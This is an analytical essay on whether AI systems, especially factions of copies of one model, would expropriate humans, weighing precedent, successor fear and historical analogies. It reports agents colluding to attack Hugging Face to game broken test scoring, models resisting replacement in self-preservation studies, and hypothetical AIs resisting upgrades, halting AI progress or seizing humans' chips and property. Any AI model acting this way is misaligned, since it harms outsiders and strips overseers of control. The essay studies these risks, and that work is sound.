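In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to leave messages for each other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR found that about 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one internal research model. All or nearly all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

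Hundreds of copies acted together against an outsider, Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they hoped Hugging Face's data would reveal how the scoring worked so that they could pass anyway. METR reports that the copies recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

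About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, but most of them do not seem to have refused. Agents started and stopped at different times, and many were not on the message board when the attack began. Among the 533 that had been there for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent took part, so at most about 50 stayed out. Some of those that joined may have done so only briefly. The LessWrong posting of METR's report includes the reasoning of one agent that judged another agent's activity malicious and decided not to participate. That agent probably had the same weights as most of the attackers, since about nine in ten agents on the board were copies of the research model.

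METR's main search found 1,074 copies of the research model on the board and 122 of Sol. If 5 per cent of the 700 attackers were copies of Sol, about 29 per cent of Sol's copies joined the attack, compared with about 62 per cent of the research model's. This comparison is rough. The gap might reflect loyalty among the research model's copies, but Sol's copies may also have been less persistent or have been active at different times.

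Much of the attack's spread came from communication between agents. Participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent after one agent found a way in and others learned of it. Some agents also acted as managers, and one of them sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, mostly for earlier projects. Agents may have treated such messages as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

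Shared weights may have made communication easier. Agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. METR thinks this may be because similar AIs were working on similar tasks. There were also small signs that the agents' choices were correlated. For example, two agents apparently invented the same kind of personal mailbox independently, about five hours apart.

Cooperation was worthwhile probably because the agents had similar tasks. A general way of passing the test would help every agent that used it, and one agent could use it without stopping the others from doing so. Even agents that cared only about their own result had reason to work on it together, just as competing firms may pay for research that all of them can use. Land and shares are different, because any that one copy takes are no longer available to the others.

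Some agents went further than self-interest required. They risked ruining their own results by running experiments whose findings would reach the others only after they themselves had stopped running. This resembles the one-sided choice that would distinguish a common goal from correlated choice, and METR paraphrases one agent as calling it altruistic. But recruiters looked for agents with little time left, and some recruits believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt because the risk to its result seemed too high. In the terms used earlier, these copies acted as if k was above 0 but well below 1.

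The agents also developed something like property. They named owners for shared files and placed "holds" on work that others should not disturb. In one case, a file that a whole team depended on disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated to restore it. It checked how long a colleague had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the agent.

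These rules did not protect outsiders. METR describes another agent that had gained access to an outside company's account and was considering whether to use it. The agent noted that the board had placed no hold on the account, as if the board's permission was what mattered. This is one case among thousands of decisions, but it is what we would expect from a team that keeps track of what its members owe each other and ignores what they owe anyone else.

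The agents also had limited trust in one another. They could not tell who had written a message just because they shared identical weights. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began to publish cryptographic keys, which let others check who had written a message, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures appeared on 13 July, when the attack was almost over, so hundreds of agents had already joined without secure identities.

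The incident had no comparison group of unrelated models with the same tasks and message board, so we can't say how many unrelated AIs would have joined. The investigators also relied on copies of Sol to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that those copies may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated or described the agents' reasoning too charitably.

Training may matter more than identity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models ran with reduced safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company's technical report traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the attack, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. Copies of a differently trained model might have behaved more like the agent that refused.

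### Agents with no savings

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no lasting wealth, so W in the earlier inequality was zero. Whether or not they trusted each other, they had no property to lose if others followed the precedent. Unrelated AIs without savings would have had no more reason to fear it. The attack is a warning about what copies can do together, but it does not show that copies with property would be equally willing to rob someone.

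The games have the same limitation. A player can lose points, but the points disappear at the end, so the player can't invest them or use them to pursue its goals elsewhere, and its opponents can't rob it years later. Most of the experiments also give every player the same prompt, whereas copies that owned property for years would have different experiences and perhaps different loyalties.

A closer test would give agents accounts that lasted for months and that they could use to buy things for their long-term tasks. The agents could then vote on whether to seize an outsider's account. Experimenters could compare copies of one model with unrelated models that had the same balances, and test both groups with and without messages between agents. If the unrelated models refused to seize the account because doing so might put their own accounts at risk, and the copies did not refuse, the result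 would directly support the objection.

The experimenters would still need to find out why the copies expected to be safe. They could let one copy give its whole balance to another that could use it better but could do nothing in return. A copy with a common goal should give the money away, while a copy that had relied on correlated choice should keep it. The second copy might also start to treat the next vote as a risk if the others learned that its account was now the smallest.

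## Whether a model would fear its successors

A faction of copies could be stronger than everyone else in the world and still lose its property later to a model not yet built. The third premise rules out this danger. Defenders of the precedent argument have good reason to dispute that premise, because newer models would overtake today's AIs too. An obsolete AI might own a great deal while doing no work that anyone needed and being unable to defend its property, like the idle humans in Assadi's future. An AI that foresaw this would not want the strong to get used to taking from the obsolete.

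In the AXRP interview, Assadi illustrated the point with three grades of working AI, ranked from A, the weakest, to C, the best. If the B and C AIs rob humans for producing nothing, the A AIs can expect the same treatment once they stop being useful, since they will still have savings. Assadi compared the rule behind such a seizure, that whoever does not work shall not eat, to War Communism, and called it bad for anyone who plans to retire. He also wondered whether AIs might choose to retire, as startup founders hope to, but his argument did not depend on this. Filan thought developers would prefer AIs that did not want to retire.

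The B AIs, and eventually the C AIs, should have the same worry, but it matters less to an AI that can expect a long wait before a stronger successor arrives. Suppose a model can gain 10 by robbing the humans now, and expects to own 50 when its successor arrives. If it values wealth at that date at 0.8 times wealth today, the 50 is worth 40 to it now. Leaving aside losses from a fight and any loss of work, the model is better off not robbing the humans if doing so would raise its chance of losing the 50 by more than 10/40, or 25 percentage points.

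At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the factor is about 0.8 if the successor is four or five years away. If the successor is forty years away, the 50 is worth only about 6.4 today, so even the certainty of losing it would not outweigh the 10. The C AIs would be the most useful members of a raid, and they might have the longest to wait. But a very patient AI would hardly discount the future, and nobody knows how patient such AIs will be.

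### Upgrades and the end of progress

Assadi himself raised the possibility that old AIs might never become obsolete because developers could keep upgrading them, and asked why they could not keep upgrading humans too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade. Assadi suggested that a digital emulation of a human should have similar advantages, but Filan replied that engineers can design AIs to be upgraded, whereas the brain did not evolve to be upgraded, and uploading it would not change that. Assadi later argued that human upgrades could be much more expensive than AI upgrades and still be worthwhile, since humans would have so much capital at risk. If he is right, humans could become useful again and would then have less need of the precedent argument.

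Upgrades might also fail to prevent obsolescence because AIs might refuse them. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AIs would have the same reasons as humans to fear improved AIs. In one of his examples, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful AI to collect the world's steel, and the new AI starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on.

Giving the new AI, AI2, a copy of AI1's goal may not help. If the goal gives AI1 credit only for the paperclips AI1 makes, the copy may give AI2 credit only for the paperclips AI2 makes, in which case AI1 has built a more capable competitor. To avoid this, Salib proposes having both AIs work on a single function, stored in one place and producing one score, so that neither can succeed without the other.

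An AI that modifies itself runs a similar risk. Salib, commenting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, points out that the modified AI might not share the original's goals and would then want to keep its new ones. An AI that refused upgrades for this reason would eventually become obsolete, as Assadi's argument requires. But some improvements, such as running on more processors, should leave its goals unchanged, so it could keep up for a while without much danger.

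An AI that feared its successors might also try to stop them from being built, which would protect it more directly than sparing humans. Salib expects AIs of roughly human ability to prefer a pause in AI progress until they can align whatever comes next, and he thinks they could cooperate to resist further improvement. AIs that owned most of the world's chips might well succeed. They would then have no stronger model to fear, and the precedent would no longer restrain them. Humans who could still build a rival model would be an obstacle to the pause, so the fear of successors might even give AIs a reason to take humans' chips and laboratories.

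Filan also suggested that progress may end once engineers have found every improvement that a given amount of matter allows. Assadi thought this was very far off. Even then, he said, the economy would keep changing as people found better ways to manage companies or as fashions changed. The AIs that were best at making one fashionable children's bracelet might lose their place to AIs that were better at making the next. That could put an AI out of work, but the precedent argument depends on successors being stronger, and a rival that makes more fashionable bracelets is not necessarily better at taking the AI's property by force.

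If everyone knew when AI progress would end, the deterrent could fail long before then. The last generation of AIs would have no successor to fear, so it might rob the generation before it. That generation, expecting to lose its property whatever it did, would have no reason to spare its own predecessors, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the date would block this reasoning, but it would also weaken the deterrent. In the example with 10 and 50, if there is only an even chance that a stronger successor will ever appear, AIs would be deterred only if robbing the humans raised the risk from such a successor by more than 50 percentage points, rather than 25.

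### Heirs and strangers

Shared identity changes what a model has to lose. A model with a common goal loses nothing when a successor with the same goal takes its wealth. It might even hand the wealth over unasked, because a more capable successor could do more with it. Suppose, as with the copies that partly shared a goal, that the model values a unit of its successor's wealth at k times a unit of its own. Losing the 50 then costs it 40 × (1 − k) in today's terms, and restraint pays only if

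q > 10 / (40 × (1 − k))

where q is again the added risk of the loss. With k at 0, the threshold is 25 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent when k is a half and to 100 per cent when k is three-quarters, at which point no precedent could deter the model.

A model with an own-account goal would see its successor as a stronger stranger, no matter how similar their training was. Salib's AI1 is in this position even though it wrote AI2's goal.

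Copies that share a goal may not share it with their successor, because the successor has different weights and its developer may have wanted it to behave differently. Assadi expects values to drift over time. In the AXRP interview he compared this to cultural evolution, in which people make and copy some kinds of AI more than others. He also pointed out that a model's values are not stored in a separate file, so they can change as the rest of the model changes. If he is right, the first premise could be true of a faction while the third was false, because its members would be at peace with each other but would all have something to lose to the next model.

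### Correlated choice across generations

Similarity between a model and its successor could also give the model a reason not to rob humans. A strong model deciding whether to rob obsolete humans faces much the same choice as its successor will face when the model is obsolete. If the model treats its own choice as evidence about how similar agents choose, robbing the humans gives it evidence that its successor will rob it. A model that considers only what its actions cause would ignore this evidence, though it might still worry about setting a precedent.

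Assadi and Filan came close to this argument. Assadi had heard people say that humans should stop eating animals to set a better norm for AIs. Filan described the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld's idea that distant civilisations could cooperate because they reason alike. Neither applied these ideas to a model and its successor.

Suppose the successor has a probability s of treating its obsolete predecessor as the predecessor treated the humans, whether by robbing or sparing. A model that robs the humans then has a probability s of losing its 50, and a model that spares them has a probability of 1 − s. The difference, 2s − 1, is more than 25 percentage points if s is above 62.5 per cent. This threshold is lower than the 71 per cent that the copies needed to keep the peace after a raid.

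Real successors may not treat a model exactly as it treated humans. A successor that would rob its predecessor 90 per cent of the time, whatever the predecessor did, gives it no reason to hold back. If the chance of being robbed is 90 per cent after a robbery and 60 per cent after restraint, restraint is only just worthwhile, even though the model will probably lose everything anyway.

Correlated choice did not help a copy that had to move first, because its twin could see the move and exploit it. The model also moves before its successor, but the successor expects a successor of its own. If the successor robs the old model, it gains evidence that the next model will rob it too. It therefore has the same reason for restraint as the old model had, as long as it reasons in the same way and does not think it is the last model in the series.

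The old model would need to know something about a successor that does not exist yet. Assadi accepts that two parties can coordinate without communicating if one can simulate the other. He rejects coordination with a party one knows nothing about, since anyone can make up an entity with any preferences. A successor falls between these two cases. The old model cannot run it in advance, but may know a good deal about the developer's methods and about its own reasoning. The successor will also be more capable, and might notice a reason to rob its predecessor that the predecessor had missed.

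The resemblance would probably fade over several generations. Suppose each model's choice shifts the next model's chance of robbing by 70 percentage points, and each generation resembles only the one before it. The effect is then 49 points (0.7 × 0.7) on the second generation and about 24 on the fourth. An owner that wants to keep its property for a long time needs all these generations not to rob it, but its own restraint is weaker evidence of how each later one will behave.

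People already face a version of this choice. Filan pointed out that humans kill pigs even though more capable AIs may one day decide what to do with humans. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that there will be more AIs later. He also thought pigs were a poor comparison because animals do not respect each other's lives, so humans break no shared norm by killing them. But people who work on AI risk have thought about more capable AIs, and Filan believed that most of them still ate meat, although more of them were vegetarian than in the general population. Expecting a more capable successor does not seem to be enough to make most people spare animals. However, humans may have less reason than a model would to treat their choices as evidence of how their successors will act, since future AIs may not think much like humans.

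The successor might also interpret the rule as "take from humans", which would leave the old model safe. Suppose that robbing the humans would raise the old model's risk by 60 percentage points if the successor applied the rule to everyone obsolete, and by nothing if it applied the rule only to humans. The expected rise would exceed 25 points only if the old model thought the broader rule more than about 42 per cent likely.

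A successor that thinks like the old model may not be satisfied with the narrower rule. If the old model robbed humans because they were rich and defenseless, and used their species only as an excuse, its successor will find the old model rich and defenseless too. The successor can then invent its own excuse, such as a distinction between current and discontinued models. But if the old model sincerely believed that only AIs should own property, a like-minded successor would believe the same, and the old model could rob humans without learning anything worrying about its own future. Correlated choice would therefore restrain an opportunistic model more than one that objects to human ownership on principle.

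### How existing models treat their replacements

Existing models can be replaced by a successor, but they have no savings for it to take. Experiments on replacement are therefore only indirect evidence about expropriation, since someone may be happy to hand over a job to a younger colleague and still object to losing a pension. The experiments can show whether models distinguish a related successor from an unrelated one.

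In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether to replace a working AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the candidate to replace it. In 1,000 such scenarios, 13 of the models changed their answer in their own favour more than 40 per cent of the time. They often cited the costs of switching when they were the system in use but dismissed those costs when they were the candidate.

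Whether the two systems were related made some difference. When the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, the rate fell from 77 to 68 per cent for one Qwen3 model and from 33 to 17 per cent for a version that reasons at length before answering. However, the 33 per cent figure had varied by about 15 points between runs. Mentioning a competitor raised both rates by about 5 points. That prompt mentioned only that a competitor would be asked as well, so the result does not show how the models would treat a competitor as their successor.

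Models also seemed to favour their own product lines when they answered under their own names and saw real test results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement 89 per cent of the time, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to almost any replacement, including some that scored lower than it did. Migliarini and colleagues could not tell whether the preference for models from the same product line came from what the models had learned about product families or from deliberate tuning.

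Shared values may matter as well as a shared name. In fictional test scenarios reported by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when it faced replacement, especially if the new model did not share its values. The company has since promised to preserve the weights of retired models and to interview the models about their retirement. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Later models may learn from their training text how one developer treated a model it no longer needed.

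*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) is the closest test of shared identity. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models on preference-free statements about what "I" refers to and when that thing ends. They then asked each model to approve its own shutdown, with its work passing either to an identical system or to an unrelated one. In another scenario, the model chose whether to train a more capable successor as its own continuation. The figures below are averages across the five models.

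| What the model identified with | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement | Made its successor a continuation of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added in training | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| One running instance | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% | 43% |

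The models that identified with their weights usually accepted an identical replacement but seldom tried to continue themselves in a successor, which would have different weights. A faction of such models could get along well with its own copies and still feel no connection to the next model. Models that identified with a goal were much more likely to treat a successor as a continuation of themselves. Developers might therefore unintentionally affect the third premise by how they teach a model to describe itself.

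Hao and Ho found little sign that the models feared their successors. A fearful model could have chosen to train a successor that put its predecessor's instructions above the human operator's, but no group did so more than 17 per cent of the time. However, the choices were hypothetical, and each version of a model came from a single training run.

A model may also accept replacement without seeing its successor as itself. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7 writing calmly about a future in which a newer version had replaced it. Its writing was also calm when the prompt said that it would cease to exist and have no successor. Written answers are weak evidence of what a model would do, but a model that really was indifferent to its own future would have little personal reason to fear a precedent.

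## Whether other AIs would object, and where they would draw the line

The fourth premise is that AIs outside the faction are too weak or too unconcerned to matter. Even copies that trusted each other completely and feared no successor might still need other AIs' work, as did the faction that owned 60 while other AIs owned 30 and humans owned 10.

### Whether a strike would work

Filan and Assadi discussed a case of this kind in the AXRP interview. The smartest AIs do 60 per cent of the work and can never be robbed, weaker AIs do 40 per cent, and humans do none. If the smartest AIs rob the humans, the weaker AIs may expect to be robbed next and go on strike, or demand wages high enough to make the robbery unprofitable.

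As mentioned earlier, Filan replied that the smartest AIs could replace the strikers with copies of themselves, and Assadi answered that the strikers could wreck their computers first. To see how many they would have to wreck, suppose the smartest AIs run on 50 computers and produce 60 units a year, while the weaker AIs run on another 50 and produce 40. The smartest AIs buy those 40 units and gain 10 units a year from the trade. If they captured all 50 of the strikers' computers intact and used them as productively as their own, they would gain 60 units a year and lose the 10 from trade. The strikers would have to destroy more than five-sixths of their computers to make the attack unprofitable.

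The strikers would have more bargaining power if their jobs suited small models better than large ones because, as Assadi pointed out, anyone who killed the small models would have to replace them. If the smartest AIs could produce just 20 units on the captured computers, destroying half of them would cancel the gain. But if the replacements shared the smartest AIs' goals, they would have no reason to strike the next time.

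Filan and Assadi left open whether weak AIs could destroy their own computers. Filan expected owners to guard computers better as the computers became more valuable, and doubted that Claude could destroy itself if it tried. Assadi noted that the average computer gets much less protection now than when a computer filled a locked room. He also thought that millions of AIs with jobs and bank accounts would have a strong motive to gain the ability to destroy their computers, since they could use it to bargain. Ownership of the data centres would matter a great deal, because a faction that rented computers to the weaker AIs could switch those AIs off and start its own copies on the same machines that day.

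A strike also hurts the faction less if it can eventually replace the strikers. Suppose the humans' property would bring the faction 5 a year permanently, and it loses 10 a year during a strike. The robbery is a mistake if the strike never ends, but if the faction can replace the strikers within two years, it loses at most 20, which the property makes up within four years.

The weaker AIs would have trouble organising a strike, because an AI that stops work alone loses its wages and the faction hardly notices.

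### What medieval merchants needed

Foreign merchants in medieval Europe had much the same problem. A ruler who wanted their trade would promise to protect them, but once they arrived with their goods, he could rob them or let a mob do it. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue that merchant guilds made the ruler's promise believable and that trade grew as a result.

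A boycott by the victims alone would not have deterred the ruler. Suppose that 100 merchants bring a city trade worth 100 a year. The city collects 10 in tax and spends 4 on protection, which leaves it 6. If it stops protecting five merchants, it saves 0.2 that year, and the five never come back. In the model, when trade is at its most efficient level, adding or losing one merchant barely changes its total value. So the other 95 might still bring in 99.75, and the city's net income would fall by only 0.015 a year. The losses would take more than thirteen years to exceed the saving.

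If all 100 merchants leave whenever the city fails to protect any of them, the city can save at most 4, once, and will lose 6 in every later year. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as

c ≤ (τ − c) × δ / (1 − δ)

where τ is the tax on each unit of trade, c is the cost of protecting it, and δ is how much the city values a coin next year relative to a coin now. In this example, the condition holds if δ is at least 0.4, so even a rather impatient ruler would behave.

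Greif restated the argument in a later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, which describes what happened to merchants who could not organise. German merchants left Bruges in 1280, along with most of the other foreign merchants, and returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then kept its word to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans, because their association in the city had no power over merchants back in Germany. In 1284, the German towns expelled Bremen from their trading posts for refusing to join an embargo on Norway, which showed that they could discipline each other. The Germans boycotted Bruges again in 1307, this time without the other foreigners, and won.

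Boycotts also become more tempting to break as they succeed. When most merchants stay away, the few who still come are worth more to the ruler, so they can believe him when he offers them good terms. During another German boycott in 1358, Bruges offered privileges to Cologne, which refused them. AIs on strike would face the same temptation, since the faction would pay most for the work it missed most. But if the strikers were also copies of one model and had a common goal, none would break the strike just to earn more than the rest. Shared identity could therefore help weaker groups resist robbery, as well as helping stronger ones commit it.

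von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, doubt that guilds needed to punish members who broke a boycott. They show that if the merchants demand compensation, each can have reasons of his own to stay away until the city pays. But for this to support efficient trade, the guild must be able to limit its membership and must punish the city only for harming its members. A merchant outside the guild gets no protection from the boycott.

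The weaker AIs could likewise form a guild that treated harm to one member as harm to all and ignored what happened to humans. Humans who don't work would make poor members, because they would have no work to withhold when another member was harmed. In the precedent argument, the legal system is in effect a single guild that everyone already belongs to, but the faction would have a strong reason to tell the other AIs that humans were never members.

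Historians also disagree about whose side the guilds were on. According to von der Fehr and Harbord, Dessi and Ogilvie (2004) argue that guilds colluded with rulers to restrict trade and share the profits at everyone else's expense, a view that Gelderblom and Grafe have called anachronistic. If Dessi and Ogilvie are right, the weaker AIs might use their bargaining power to get a share of the humans' property instead of defending it.

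### When one group helps to rob another

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models how a ruler can exploit such divisions. He treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ. The ruler faces two groups, A and B, and needs the support of only one. The ruler has to back down if both groups resist, but can rob B if A goes along with it.

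Suppose each group owns 8, and the ruler takes 6 from B and gives 2 of it to A. If both groups had resisted, they would have stopped him and each lost 1. A ends up with 10 if it accepts the bribe and 7 if it resists. It should resist only if accepting would raise its chance of later losing 6 by more than 50 percentage points. Even without the bribe, A should resist only if it thinks standing by would raise that chance by more than about 17 points.

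Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution, with the Tories as A. In the early 1680s, Charles II drove his Whig opponents out of local government with the Tories' support. His brother James II then turned on the Tories as well, and in 1688 leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights that followed listed things that no monarch could do to anyone, which made it easier for both parties to recognise when they should resist together.

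Whigs and Tories could each expect to benefit from protecting the other, because each might need the other's help later. Idle humans could not rescue the weaker AIs from the faction, but they could pay AIs for protection. Humans who owned 10 might pay 4, which is more than the third of the spoils that the faction offered as a bribe in the earlier calculation. But guards strong enough to hold off the faction could also take the remaining 6, so the humans would need to know what would stop the guards from doing so.

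Other AIs might want to protect the legal system for their own sake. Filan worried that even if robbing humans was never quite rational, each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying it, and that the first robbery would leave less reason to refrain from the next. Assadi found this somewhat concerning but thought that AIs might police one another. If 100 AIs act independently, the chance that at least one tries is 39 per cent. If they are copies whose choices always match, the chance is only 0.5 per cent, but if one tries, all 100 do. Rival AIs acting as police could stop one robber far more easily than a hundred.

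### Hens, ants and ice cream

Whether the other AIs resist depends partly on whether they see any connection between the humans' property and their own. *If Anyone Builds It* says they would not, comparing the situation to a farmer taking eggs from his hens. The same page describes an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board of options. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the city's humans would soon hold nearly all the real power, regardless of the law.

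These comparisons make the humans' position look absurd from the start, because nobody has ever treated hens or mice as owners who could sell property. By 2100, in Assadi's future, AIs would have spent decades buying land and shares from humans, and an AI that bought a field from a human owns it only because the human had the right to sell it. AIs might also co-own companies with humans or hold loans secured on human property. The robbers would have to decide which of these claims still held, and a careless decision could lose other AIs money, giving them a reason to object even if they felt safe from robbery themselves. But a careful faction could honour every past sale and every debt to an AI, and take only what humans still owned.

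Guive Assadi also thinks animals are a misleading comparison. He follows Katja Grace, who argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. An ant that understood instructions could be useful for cleaning the insides of pipes. Humans can understand an offer, so AIs would not face that barrier with them. Filan replied in the AXRP interview that advanced AIs might rely on economic arrangements as far beyond humans as companies are beyond ants. Assadi answered that Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on a beach, even though he probably doesn't understand how Amazon is organised.

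That example shows that property can be secure despite a huge gap in sophistication, but not what would happen without a government stronger than both parties. Amazon would face police and courts if it robbed the ice cream seller. The fourth premise is about whether anyone would protect humans in the same way.

### Who would be next

Some critics of the precedent argument propose that a group needs two things to rob another safely: enough force, and a marker that shows its members whom they may rob, so that they don't turn on each other. The difference between humans and AIs looks like an excellent marker, because it is easy to check and no AI will ever become human. But the same robbery would fit several rules, so it wouldn't show which one the robbers were following.

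| Rule behind the taking | Who else could lose property |
|---|---|
| Humans may not own property | Perhaps uploaded people and AIs that hold property for humans |
| Those who produce nothing may not own property | Any AI that becomes obsolete |
| The strong may take from the weak | Everyone except the strongest |
| Only one model and its relatives may own property | All other AIs |

The other AIs would see the robbery but wouldn't know what rule the faction was following. Suppose they first thought it 70 per cent likely that the faction would respect everyone's property, 20 per cent likely that it would rob only humans and 10 per cent likely that it would rob anyone weaker than itself. Once it robs the humans, they can rule out the first possibility. The other two were in a ratio of two to one, so the chance that the faction would rob anyone weaker rises from 10 to 33 per cent. The robbery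 alarms them even though they still think they are probably safe.

If the faction said it robbed humans only because they are a special case, that would do little to reassure other AIs, since a faction willing to rob anyone would say the same. But suppose the other AIs had thought from the start that the faction was very unlikely to rob anyone it could, with a probability of, say, 1 per cent, and had put the probability that it would rob only humans at 29 per cent. The robbery would then raise the first estimate to just over 3 per cent. AIs that had known the faction for decades might have good reason for such confidence.

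In a private note usually dated to 1854, Abraham Lincoln argued that the reasons a white man might give for enslaving a black man could also justify enslaving the white man. If the reason was colour, the first person he met with fairer skin could enslave him. If it was intellect, anyone cleverer could, and if it was self-interest, anyone who stood to gain could. An AI that robbed humans because they were less intelligent would be relying on the argument from intellect, and a more intelligent AI could use the same argument to rob it.

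Guive Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. Niemöller had thought Christians were safe, and he became an opponent when the regime began to target those of Jewish ancestry, including some members of his own congregation. But many other Germans bought Jewish property cheaply and were never targeted themselves.

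People who expect AIs to stay divided reply that groups rarely choose allies by how similar they are. Germany and Britain had much in common in 1914, yet each fought the other with the help of peoples less like itself. Assadi, who made the same point about coalitions of humans and AIs, thinks slavery could be an exception, because enslaved people have a reason to see all free people as the enemy. His example is Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804, after the formerly enslaved population had won its independence.

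Haiti's 1805 constitution supports both sides. It barred white people from owning property but made exceptions for certain naturalised Germans and Poles, and some of the Poles had changed sides during the war. It also declared that all Haitians would be known as black. So the new state did use a line based on kind to decide who could own property, but it adjusted that line to include its allies. AIs that wanted to rob most humans but keep a few useful ones as allies could do the same.

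### Slavery beside secure property

American slavery is strong evidence against the claim that robbing one group must make all owners feel unsafe. The United States kept slavery for almost ninety years after independence, while white citizens' property was about as safe as anywhere in the world. By 1860, roughly four million people, one in eight of the population, were enslaved. White landowners did not generally expect to be enslaved next, and banks accepted enslaved people as security for loans.

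Property law even helped keep the victims enslaved. Once the law treated people as property, slaveholders could describe abolition as theft, and in the *Dred Scott* case of 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not bar slavery from the western territories. Similarly, a faction that had robbed the humans could, once it legally owned what it had taken, describe any proposal to give it back as a threat to property rights.

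The danger did spread to people close to the line. Kidnappers sold free black Americans into slavery, and under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 a person accused of escaping could not testify or have a jury. Similarly, uploaded humans, or AIs that worked mainly for human clients, might have more to fear than other AIs from a line between AIs and humans.

Slavery also endangered people who owned no slaves. In the AXRP interview, Assadi described the debate in Virginia's legislature after Nat Turner's 1831 rebellion. One participant compared owning slaves to running a tiger farm, which may profit the farmer but puts the neighbours at risk. Virginia kept slavery anyway, and it took a civil war to end it. Many of the northern whites who had opposed slavery's expansion worried about competing with slave labour or about the slaveholders' political power. So outsiders did object out of self-interest,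 but only after several generations of slavery.

Slavery differs from the case of the idle humans because slaveholders wanted their victims' labour. The seizure of Native American land is a closer match.

### The Cherokees

Assadi treats the removal of the Cherokees as a mistake by the robbers. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could get the rest through a semi-coerced sale. The plan was working with the Cherokees until settlers invaded their land and Andrew Jackson, president from 1829 to 1837, stopped honouring the government's agreements. Other tribes then had less reason to negotiate, which made later wars worse.

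He is right that the Cherokees had done much of what Jefferson asked. By the late 1820s, they had a written constitution, a newspaper and many settled farms. But he draws too sharp a contrast between the two presidents. In 1802, Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Native American land titles in the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. The next year, Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run into debt, because they would then give up land to pay.

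More police alone would not have solved the problem, because the state itself was taking the land. Georgia extended its laws over Cherokee territory and carried on after the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that it had no right to do so. It surveyed the land and gave it to white citizens by lottery. The army forced out about 16,000 Cherokees in 1838, and by a common estimate some 4,000 died.

Georgia's land lottery is hard to reconcile with the precedent argument. The state took the Cherokees' land but gave the new owners secure titles to it, so those owners had no reason to think Georgia would take their land too.

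Assadi's claim about the effect on other tribes is more plausible. The Seminoles of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842, in a war in which the United States spent more than $30 million and lost about 1,500 soldiers. The war began before the army removed the Cherokees, so the Seminoles were resisting the policy in general rather than reacting to what happened to their neighbours. Still, the people with most reason to feel threatened were on the same side of the line as the victims. If all humans were robbed at once, nobody on their side would be left to fight a later war.

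Jefferson's plan also shows why human survival and trade may not be enough to count as success. Assadi thinks the plan was economically rational, though he does not call it just. AIs that followed it might tell humans who owned 10 that they could live comfortably on 1, and press them to sell the other 9 on terms the AIs chose. The humans would survive, and the AIs could describe the sales as trade.

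### Tasmania

Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which total expropriation benefited the people who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the Tasmanians off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and he says they lost most of their technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, he argues, they found no authorities to negotiate with. The Europeans killed most of the Tasmanians in a brief war and sent the rest to an island, which he tentatively called Baffin Island, where they gradually died out. He doubts that AIs would treat humans this way, because the gap in capability between Europeans and Tasmanians was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

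The exiles went to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast, not Baffin Island, which is in Canada. The claim that nobody could negotiate is a more serious problem. The Tasmanians killed about 200 colonists, and the governor declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent a line of more than 2,000 men across the settled districts, with very little success. His envoy, George Augustus Robinson, got most of the survivors to leave. Robinson travelled with Aboriginal companions and talked to one group after another.

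In 1846, some of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria. They wrote that they had given up their country under an agreement and had not been taken prisoner, and that they had kept their side of the agreement. By 1847, fewer than fifty people remained at the settlement. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians still live on the island.

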